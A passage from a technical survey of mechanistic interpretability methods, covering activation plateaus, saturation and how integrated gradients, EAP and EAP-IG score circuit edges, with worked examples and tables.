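$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ and $\bar\delta$ is the average change, weighted by $p$. In the two-name example, lowering the logit difference from 3.56 to 0 raises the KL divergence to 0.57, but the first tenth of that change raises it by only 0.002. The gradient is generally nonzero at other points on the path, so moving away from the clean input solves this problem even if the model itself has no flat regions. Reversing the order of the two distributions doesn't help, since the minimum stays in the same place.

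### Plateaus in the residual stream

Other researchers have studied flat regions in whole models, outside circuit analysis, by changing the residual stream at an early layer and measuring how much the output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The paper calls such a region an *activation plateau*.

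Some of this flatness comes from using KL divergence, which has zero gradient where the two output distributions match. But Heimersheim and Mendel also rotated artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, and the divergence rose immediately. Both cases use the same metric, so it can't explain the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the last token's residual stream after the first layer with 50 evenly spaced points, in turn, on the straight line between activations from two prompts. At each point they measured the distance between the final-layer activations and those of the unmodified run. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the distance stayed low, jumped sharply and then levelled off. They concluded that the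 residual stream is divided into stable regions with sharp boundaries.

They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models and steepened during training, while randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines. The plateaus therefore come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

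They also plotted the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions, which is close to the usual circuit metric. It followed the same pattern, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. But when the two prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance in Qwen2-0.5B grew almost linearly. Clean and corrupted inputs are matched prompts that differ in one detail, but that detail is chosen to change the answer. Whether they lie in one stable region or two probably depends on the task.

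### Freezing attention and MLPs in turn

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) tested which components produce the plateaus. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They interpolated between each pair's activations along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the intermediate vectors didn't become unusually short.

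They froze attention by setting each layer's attention output to its average over the interpolation steps. The plateaus remained, and the curve changed only slightly. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way instead, the plateaus disappeared. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original, so plateaus don't require layer normalisation. However, that version was fine-tuned from the original, and a model trained without layer normalisation from the start might behave differently.

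They also measured how sensitive each MLP's output was to its input. Sensitivity peaked at the boundary between plateaus, and the plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the interpolation and the measurement. Their explanation is that the sensitivities of successive layers roughly multiply. For example, if each layer stretches small differences by a factor of 1.2 at the boundary and shrinks them by a factor of 0.8 elsewhere, the factors after ten layers are 6.2 and 0.11. The gradient on the plateau is therefore about 58 times smaller than at the boundary, although no single layer is close to saturated.

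Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of MLP gates in Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts, while the output crossed only one boundary.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of structure in larger models, namely Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers moved activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measured how much a block of layers stretched each part of the circle. Between two activations from real text they found a barrier, a zone of strong stretching with a calmer region on either side. Pairs of artificial activations mostly had no such barrier. In 128 new pairs, the height of the barrier alone separated real from artificial activations with scores between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

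Finlayson and colleagues write that MLPs are the main cause, citing their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim. In some experiments, they isolated the MLPs by removing all the context except a start marker. These experiments show that MLPs can produce the structure with almost no context, but they can't measure how much attention adds with a full prompt.

The size of a plateau also depends on the direction of the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. One was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. The most sensitive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL divergence. Directions built from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", generally moved the output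 more than random directions did. The difference between a clean and a corrupted activation is such a direction, so experiments with random directions probably overstate how flat the path between the two activations is.

It is still unclear why models learn plateaus. Plateaus might correct the interference that arises when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim prefer this explanation, but they also consider general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where real ones lie. Attribution patching encounters the same flat gradient under all three explanations.

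### A flat output does not mean a flat edge

A plateau and a saturation region are different things. Plateau experiments move a whole residual vector and record the total change in the output, while Zhang and colleagues' definition concerns the gradient at one component's input. For a path in embedding space, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dM}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \Delta_i^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_i} M ,$$

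and each gradient on the right adds up the effects of every route from that token to the output. If one route raises the metric and another lowers it by the same amount, the output is flat although edges on both routes have large gradients. This could easily happen in the indirect object circuit, where some heads raise the logit of the correct name and others lower it. Conversely, one edge can have a gradient of zero while the metric changes steeply through the rest of the model.

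In the thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, Nonaka (2026) defines the plateau around an activation as the connected set of activations whose outputs all lie within a chosen distance of the original output. This definition limits how far the output moves but not how steeply it changes, so a region where the output has many small, steep ripples would still count as a plateau.

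The freezing experiment may also not apply to circuits. Shinkle and Heimersheim changed the last token and read the output at the same position, so the change could reach the output without moving between positions. In the indirect object task, the changed name comes several tokens before the end, and only attention can carry its effect to the last position. Freezing attention in this task would remove the whole effect, whether or not there was a plateau. Their experiment shows that MLPs flatten the response to a change at the current token, but not what flattens the response to a change at an earlier token.

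The softmax can produce a plateau when the inputs are chosen for it. If one residual vector's query matches the key at position 3 and another's matches the key at position 6, attention switches abruptly from one position to the other halfway between the two vectors. When the score at position 3 falls from 8 to 0 and the score at position 6 rises from 0 to 8, this is the example with a gap of $-8 + 16\alpha$.

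### How much of the flatness comes from the softmax

The best evidence that the softmax matters is still the Pythia-12B experiment, in which exact recomputation of the attention weights recovered many of the queries and keys that attribution patching had missed. The docstring model that Syed and colleagues tested adds some support. For its worst outliers, the metric levelled off before the activation reached its corrupted value. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so GELU neurons can't be the reason, which leaves attention and layer normalisation.

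Other evidence suggests that gradients vanish in MLPs. On subject-verb agreement, the circuit that EAP found in GPT-2 small was much less faithful than those found by EAP-IG or activation patching, although it shared many edges with the activation patching circuit. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP missed one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP. That edge does not feed directly into an attention score, but the gradient could still have vanished in a later head or, if they too scored this task by probabilities, in the metric.

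It is generally hard to tell where a component's error comes from by looking at the component alone. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole model's metric with respect to that neuron. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. The paper concludes that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component. Its test covers MLP neurons, so it doesn't contradict the success of recomputing the softmax for queries and keys, where the softmax comes immediately after the patch. But it does suggest that this kind of fix will miss flatness that builds up over later layers.

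Practitioners disagree about how much vanishing gradients matter in current models. Some report that gradient attributions, especially integrated ones, nearly match the effects of ablating each component. In their experience, the method works well on the toy tasks tried so far, and the harder problem is interpreting the scores. Others reply that the derivative of a saturated softmax approaches zero, which removes the whole pathway behind it from the gradient. This worries them because a model is most likely to saturate where it has learned to do something reliably, which is the structure circuit researchers most want to find. But they say they don't know how often saturation hides a pathway this way in modern language models.

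Both sides could be right about different edges. Attribution patching can agree with ablation for most components and still miss the few queries that control where a decisive head attends. To find out how common this is, one could repeat Zhang and colleagues' measurement on every edge of several circuits, with 50 values of $\alpha$ instead of five, and then recompute the gradients with each softmax replaced by its exact change. If an edge's gradient recovered, attention would be the cause of its flatness. Otherwise, the cause would be MLPs, normalisation or the metric.

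## How integrated gradients deals with flat regions

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient at the clean input with an average of gradients along a path between the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to find which pixels or words are responsible for a network's output, partly because plain gradients vanish where the output is flat. If we could compute the average exactly, flat stretches of the path would cause no error. In practice we can only sample some points, and the model may behave oddly there. Even the exact average measures something different from activation patching.

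### Definition and completeness

Let $F$ be the output we want to explain, $x$ the clean input and $x'$ the corrupted input, which most work on attribution calls the *baseline*. The attribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. When $m = 1$, this uses only the gradient at the clean input, so attribution patching is integrated gradients with a single step.

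The attributions add up to the difference in output between the two inputs, a property called *completeness*. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big),$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i .$$

The second line assumes that integrating a function's derivative gives back the function. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this needed only a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point to Cantor's staircase as a counterexample, because it is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions that can't change faster than some fixed rate and are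 differentiable at almost every point of the path. GPT-2 meets these conditions because GELU, softmax and layer normalisation are all smooth.

### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan and colleagues found that they couldn't test attribution methods reliably by experiment, since a strange result might come from the model, the altered data or the method. They therefore chose a method by the conditions, or axioms, it satisfies. Besides completeness, these include *implementation invariance*, which requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function. *Linearity* requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. A variable that the function ignores must get zero attribution. If the two inputs differ in only one variable and the outputs differ, that variable must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient at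 the clean input can violate this last condition when the output is flat there.

Many paths satisfy these conditions. The proof of completeness also works for curved paths, and each path can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable variables with equal values at both ends get equal attributions. Lerma and Lucas disproved this with a rule that uses a straight path whenever two variables start equal and end equal, and a curved path otherwise. The rule satisfies the symmetry condition because the condition doesn't apply to the second case. They add that the example is artificial and that they see no reason to give up the straight path.

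Averages over several paths also satisfy the conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the corrected result. It requires completeness, linearity, zero credit for ignored variables, and no negative attributions if the function never decreases on the way from $x'$ to $x$. For smooth enough functions, the methods that meet these requirements are exactly the averages over monotone paths, along which no coordinate reverses direction. Adding symmetry and *affine scale invariance* singles out the straight line among monotone paths. Affine scale invariance means that shifting and stretching the inputs should not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, 2022).

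Another argument for the straight line concerns hidden layers, whose activations have no natural set of axes. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attributing one layer's activations to another's, argues that if we rotate the axes until the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, and only the straight path guarantees this. The post leaves the choice of baseline open. One commenter said we don't need completeness, and the reply was that attributions without any such bound can hardly be called attributions.

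The axioms also don't guarantee that the attributions are useful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Once the question is precise, they say, running the model many times can work better. Activation patching is a method of this kind used in circuit research. Completeness is therefore a reason to trust the sum of the attributions, but the individual attributions need separate evidence.

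### A flat stretch adds nothing

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Let the corrupted input be 0 and the clean input 2. The gradient at the clean input is 0, so an estimate from that gradient alone is 0, although the outputs differ by 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying this average of 1/2 by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the correct difference of 1.

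The flat half contributes zero because nothing happens there. The attention head with two positions works the same way. As the gap between its scores goes from −8 to +8, its output is $\sigma(-8+16\alpha)$, and the exact integral is

$$\int_0^1 16\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,d\alpha = \sigma(8) - \sigma(-8) = 0.999 .$$

The steep 45% of the path supplies 95% of this total, and the flat part supplies the rest. The integral would still equal the change in output for a more decisive head.

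*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that integrated gradients can also fail when its path lies in flat or nearly flat regions. This objection is stronger for a single variable than for the total attribution. A variable's gradient can be zero along the whole path even though changing that variable alone would alter the output. The total can't fail this way, because completeness makes it equal to the difference in output between the two ends of the path. If the output differs, the path can't be flat all the way, and if it doesn't, there is no difference to attribute.

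Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of this, although they use it for a different purpose. Let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x' = (0,0)$ and $x = (1,3)$. Because $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two on the straight path, integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and gives $x_2$ 0, however many steps we use. The gradient at the clean input is also 0 for $x_2$. But setting either variable alone back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so activation patching would assign each an effect of 1. A behaviour that needs two conditions, one of them exceeded by a wide margin, could have the same structure.

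### Too few steps

A sum with few steps may miss the steep part of the path or give it too much weight. This table shows the estimate for the two-position head, and for a head whose gap runs from −16 to +16:

| Gradients averaged | Gap from −8 to +8 | Gap from −16 to +16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.05 |
| Exact integral | 0.999 | 1.000 |

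With two steps, one gradient falls exactly on the peak and counts for half the path, so the estimate is far too high. With three steps, the gradients fall on either side of the peak, so the estimate is too low. Averaging only the gradients at the two inputs gives 0.005 for the first head, no better than attribution patching, because both ends of the path are flat.

The error depends on how far the gap moves between one sample and the next. If it moves by 3.2, as it does with five steps for the first head or ten for the second, the error is about 5%. At 1.6 the error is negligible. The samples also have to cover the ends of the path. If the gap runs from −2 to +14, five steps give 0.61 instead of 0.88, because the sum leaves out the gradient at the corrupted input, where this head is still steep. Heads differ in where they are steep, so a small number of steps will overestimate some edges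 and underestimate others in the same circuit, which changes their ranking.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking completeness and adding steps if the sum is too far off. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, 2024) ran this check on BERT and RoBERTa, two older transformer language models, using 100 randomly chosen texts from each of three classification datasets. For the large BERT model on news articles, the sum first came within 5% of the true difference by 100 steps for more than 60 texts, and by 1,000 steps for 98.

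These counts are somewhat optimistic, because the error can drop below 5% at one step count and rise again at a higher one. For some texts it was still above 700% with 5,000 steps, although a percentage error can look very large when the two outputs are close. Makino and colleagues traced the failures to the gradient, which is zero along most of the path and changes sharply only in a few places. In one case, 870 steps captured a spike that 270 steps had missed. We would expect this profile from saturated components, so flat regions cause errors when the steps miss the few places where the gradient changes.

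Newer language models also need many steps to explain a prediction by its input tokens. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for most of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the rest. Circuit research uses far fewer steps. Hanna and colleagues use five, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) ran attribution patching with one to seven. The difference in attribution similarity it measured was 0.10 with two or three steps, rose to 0.31 with four, and stayed between 0.26 and 0.29 with five to seven.

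Circuit researchers can probably use fewer steps because their two inputs are usually matched prompts that differ in one detail, so the path is short. They also average over many prompts and need a good ranking more than exact values. An edge can still be scored wrongly if its steep part falls between the same two samples on every prompt.

We could also make the attributions add up exactly. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) does this by assigning to each segment of a path through the layers the difference in output between the segment's two ends, so the sum is exact with any number of steps. In the same tests, the ordinary sum had an error of order $1/m$. But running the model on the two inputs already gives the total, and *IG-Lens* assigns only one number to each segment. When many components change together along one path, we still need gradients to divide each step's change among them, and those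 shares can be wrong even if the total is exact. The completeness check can miss such mistakes too, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

### Gradients that stay large where the output is flat

The output can stay nearly flat along part of the integration path even when individual components have large gradients, because their effects cancel. Integrated gradients still adds each component's effect to its attribution there.

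In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much saturation affects integrated gradients in three image classifiers. For each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they followed the straight path from a blank baseline to the photograph in 200 steps. They found the point $\alpha^*$ where the correct label's logit had completed 90% of its total rise, then computed the attributions before and after that point separately.

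| Model | Average $\alpha^*$ | Size of attributions after $\alpha^*$ ÷ size before | Faithfulness, full path | Faithfulness, path up to $\alpha^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

By completeness, the attributions after $\alpha^*$ add up to only a tenth of the change in the logit. This sum is small because positive and negative pixel attributions nearly cancelled, but as a vector the attributions after $\alpha^*$ were about twice as large as those before it. The full attribution therefore resembled the flat part more than the steep part, with cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.63 respectively for Inception-v3.

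To measure faithfulness, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in ranked order, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and took the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. Stopping at $\alpha^*$ increased this area by 11 to 17%, and the attributions also changed less when they added a little noise to the image. Integrating over only the flat part gave by far the worst ranking. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that gradients are low-quality where an image model's output is saturated and better where it changes.

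This could affect circuits because researchers rank edges by absolute score. Suppose that along a flat stretch one edge raises the metric by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. These contributions cancel, so completeness still holds, but both edges rank above one that contributed 0.2 where the metric rose. The two edges belong in the circuit if they really oppose each other, but not if their gradients are mostly noise, and researchers can't tell which from the score.

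Evidence from transformers doesn't clearly support the same conclusion. In Makino and colleagues' experiments, the gradient was zero on most of the path, not large and noisy. A saturated attention head also blocks noise along with signal in its queries and keys, though not in its values. Zhang and colleagues claim that saturated regions make EAP-IG less accurate, but the edge they measured had a gradient near zero at both ends of the path, so it would accumulate almost nothing there. Some of the five samples are wasted on these flat regions, and only the rest measure the steep part. One could test for noise by repeating Miglani and colleagues' split on a circuit task and comparing the circuits from the two parts of the path.

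Miglani and colleagues used logits as their metric. They note that using a probability instead can shrink the gradients on the flat part of the path when the model ends up certain.

### Inputs that no text produces

The intermediate points on a straight path between two prompts do not correspond to real prompts. For example, the embedding halfway between "John" and "Sally" belongs to no token, and the model was not trained on it. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) measures this problem by the distance from each point to the nearest real word, and reduces it by moving the points towards real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also warns that evenly spaced points on the line may be far from any word in the vocabulary, and looks for words near them.

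The baseline affects how serious this is. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined the path from an all-zero input to a real sentence in LLaMA-3.2. Near the zero end, at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, where attention heads tend to put weight regardless of content. These gradients dominated the integral, and in one example they obscured the attribution to "Columbia", which a single gradient had shown as the reason for the prediction "liberal".

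Liu and colleagues also tested the rankings by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with padding and measuring the fall in the correct word's log probability. Whether integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient multiplied by the input depended on the model and the test. On passages whose last word depends on the whole context, integrated gradients scored 0.77 in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the single gradient method scored 1.32, where higher is better. The two methods practically tied in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models. When tokens were replaced with zero vectors instead, integrated gradients did better in 4 of 12 comparisons.

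A corrupted prompt is a much better starting point than a row of zeros. In the indirect object task, both ends of the path are ordinary text, and every token except one keeps its real embedding throughout. The inputs between the ends are still blended, though. For the two-position head, nearly all the credit comes from the middle of the path, where the blending is heaviest, so the estimate for such a head depends mostly on how the model behaves on inputs it never receives.

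### Sharing credit on a joint path

Even with exact gradients and well-behaved midpoints, integrated gradients doesn't reproduce activation patching, because it moves all the variables together. For example, the head with two redundant positions has values of 1, 1 and 0 and scores of 8, 8 and 0 on the clean input. If the corrupted scores are 0, 0 and 8, attention moves to the third position and the output falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

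Let $p$ be the combined weight of the first two positions, which is also the output. By the gradient formula for attention scores, the gradient is $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$ for each of the first two scores and $-p(1-p)$ for the third. All three scores change by 8 in size, so at every point on the path their contributions are in the ratio 1:1:2. The total drop of 0.999 is therefore split into a quarter, a quarter and a half:

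| Score | Estimated drop from the clean gradient | Drop when patched alone | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position, 8 to 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| Second position, 8 to 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| Third position, 0 to 8 | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.999 |

Patching either of the first two scores alone has almost no effect, but integrated gradients assigns a quarter of the drop to each because both fall along the joint path while the third rises. This attribution of 0.25 overestimates the effect of a single patch by a factor of more than a thousand.

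The shares also depend on the path. If we change the scores one after another, in the order of the table, their shares are 0.0002, 0.33 and 0.67. Averaging over all six orders gives the *Shapley value*, a standard way of sharing gains in game theory, which here agrees almost exactly with the straight path. The two methods differ for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ above, where the Shapley value gives each variable 1/2 and integrated gradients gives 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that economists had used since the 1970s to divide the cost of a project among the people it serves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that none is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline and path along with the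 attribution scores.

If the path changed one activation and kept everything else clean, completeness would make that activation's attribution exactly equal to the effect of patching it. But each activation would then need its own path, with several backward passes, while activation patching needs a single forward pass. Integrated gradients saves compute only when all components share a path, so that the same few gradients can be used to score every component. Each score is therefore a share of the output change produced by moving the whole input from corrupted to clean.

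## Integrated gradients applied to circuit edges

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to score a circuit's edges. It replaces the single gradient in EAP's formula with the average gradient along the straight path between the two prompts. Circuit researchers still use it widely in 2026. EAP-IG takes a few times as much compute as EAP and often finds much more faithful circuits. But completeness doesn't hold for most edges, and EAP-IG is hardly more accurate than EAP at estimating the effects of activation patching.

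### The algorithm

EAP-IG needs a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, so that each token embedding has a counterpart. For each pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's outputs, $z_u$ (clean) and $z'_u$ (corrupted).
2. For $k = 1, \dots, m$, blend the token embeddings of the two prompts into $x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')$.
3. Run the model forward on each blend and then backward, and record the gradient of the loss at the input of every component.
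4. Average the $m$ gradients at each component's input.
5. For every edge, multiply the source's activation difference by the average gradient at the target:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big).$$

The scores are averages over all prompt pairs, and the greedy search builds a circuit from them as before. The last blend is the clean prompt, so five steps take six forward passes and five backward passes, while EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

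EAP-IG blends only the embeddings, and the model computes all later activations from the blended input. The method also works with KL divergence, which plain EAP can't use.

### Completeness fails at inner edges

The formula multiplies the average gradient by the full activation difference. This is exact for the embeddings because they change at a constant rate along the path, but a component deeper in the model may barely change for most of the path and then shift suddenly.

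Let $z_u(\alpha)$ be the output of $u$ on the blended input. By the chain rule, the edge from $u$ to $v$ contributes

$$C_{uv} = \int_0^1 \Big(\frac{dz_u}{d\alpha}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_v M \; d\alpha$$

to the change in the metric. With infinitely many steps, EAP-IG instead computes

$$S_{uv} = \Big(\int_0^1 \frac{dz_u}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\int_0^1 \nabla_v M \; d\alpha\Big).$$

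An edge's exact contribution is the average, along the path, of the activation's rate of change times the gradient. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average rate of change by the average gradient. The two results differ by the covariance of the rate of change and the gradient along the path, which is zero if either is constant. EAP-IG therefore underestimates an edge's contribution when the activation changes fastest where the gradient is largest, and overestimates it when most of the change happens where the gradient is small.

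In GPT-2 small, 445 edges leave the embeddings, one for each input of a later component. Their scores add up to the full change in the metric, apart from the error of using few steps. The scores of the other 32,046 edges are not guaranteed to add up this way. Even exact contributions add up to the total only over all the edges that cross a given depth of the model, not over every edge in it, because a signal that passes through several components crosses several edges and is counted each time.

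The loss of credit can be large when one decisive head feeds another. Suppose the head whose output rises as $h = \sigma(-8+16\alpha)$ sets the gap between a second head's scores to $-8 + 16h$, and the metric is the second head's output. The metric then rises from 0.0003 to 0.9997. The edge between the heads carries the whole change, so its contribution should be 0.999. Patching the edge lowers the metric by the same amount.

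| Score of the edge | 5 steps | 20 steps | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.035 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times the activation's own movement | 0.065 | 1.01 | 0.999 |

EAP-IG loses about three quarters of the effect even with exact integration, because the second head's gradient is large only in the middle of the path, where the first head's output changes about four times as fast as it does on average. This is still much better than plain EAP, which gives the edge a score of 0.005. With five steps, neither row is close, because the first head's output jumps from 0.17 to 0.83 between two samples.

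### Conductance

The exact form is older than EAP-IG. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the *conductance* of a hidden neuron $y$ as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The conductances of all neurons in one layer add up to the difference in output. The original implementation scaled badly because it needed custom gradient operations. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) removed the need for these operations by noticing that the sum over inputs is the neuron's rate of change, $dy/d\alpha$. We can therefore multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and add the products. This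 method is in the second row of the table above. Applying it to edges would take no more forward or backward passes than EAP-IG, but would need a separate multiplication for each step.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also examined an earlier measure, *internal influence*, which averages the gradient without accounting for the change in activation. If a neuron computes $-x$ and the output copies it, then raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the neuron's internal influence is +1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation difference, which is −1, so it gives the correct value of −1.

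Conductance is a better way to divide the output change along the path, but it isn't always a better estimate of the effect of activation patching. Suppose the metric is the product $ab$ of two activations, where $a$ switches from 0 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and $b$ switches at $\alpha = 0.75$. Patching either one alone lowers the metric from 1 to 0. Conductance assigns 0 to $a$, since $b$ is still 0 when $a$ changes, and 1 to $b$. EAP-IG assigns them 0.25 and 0.75, while the plain gradient at the clean input correctly assigns 1 to each.

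In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance predicted the effects of ablation no better than a single gradient times the activation difference. They ablated the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their baseline values, and compared the change in output with the neurons' summed scores. In the second layer, the mean error was 256 for conductance and 255 for the single gradient. They warn against generalising from this result, because a single gradient is vulnerable to saturation.

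### Other ways to interpolate

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a version that interpolates activations instead of embeddings. They keep the clean prompt, move one part of the model from its clean to its corrupted activation in ten steps, and average the gradients over those steps. If only one component moves, the exact integral equals its activation patching effect. Components that don't depend on each other can share passes, but components in successive layers can't, because moving an earlier one would change the later one. The number of passes therefore grows with depth. GPT-2 small has 25 successive blocks that write to the residual stream (the embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs), so five steps for each would take 125 forward and backward passes instead of five.

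A version that needs less compute moves every component at once. It is used in AutoCircuit, a library that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) released with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. At each step, the code replaces every component's output with a mixture of its current value and its corrupted value, so the corruption compounds with depth. If four components in a row pass on a signal unchanged, only $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the clean signal remains after the fourth at $\alpha = 0.8$, and less than 3% remains at $\alpha = 0.4$. Deep components therefore stay close to their corrupted values for most of the path.

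The simplest alternative does no interpolation. At Nanda's suggestion, Hanna and colleagues tested the average of the gradients on the clean and the corrupted prompt:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_v L(x) + \nabla_v L(x')\big).$$

This *clean-corrupted average* differs from EAP-IG with two steps, which uses the gradients at the midpoint and the clean end. The clean-corrupted average is correct whenever the gradient changes linearly along the path, but it misses gradient changes that occur only in the middle.

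In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits about as faithful as the slower method of Marks and colleagues, and more faithful than the AutoCircuit version on every task except indirect object identification. It outperformed the clean-corrupted average on only one of the six tasks. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) later chose the clean-corrupted average for *SAGE*, a framework for testing sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into more interpretable features), because it requires less compute and performed comparably.

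Papers often mix up these versions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, cite Hanna and colleagues and write that they interpolate between embeddings, but the formula in their appendix interpolates the activation on each edge. *Wired for Overconfidence*, from the same research group, and *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also define the path on activations. All three use five steps. Other recent papers describe the input version correctly, including *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which applies it to Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. The benchmark *MIB* lists the two versions as separate methods. When a paper gives only the activation formula, we can't tell which version its code ran, and the two can rank the same edges differently.

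### Faithfulness on six tasks

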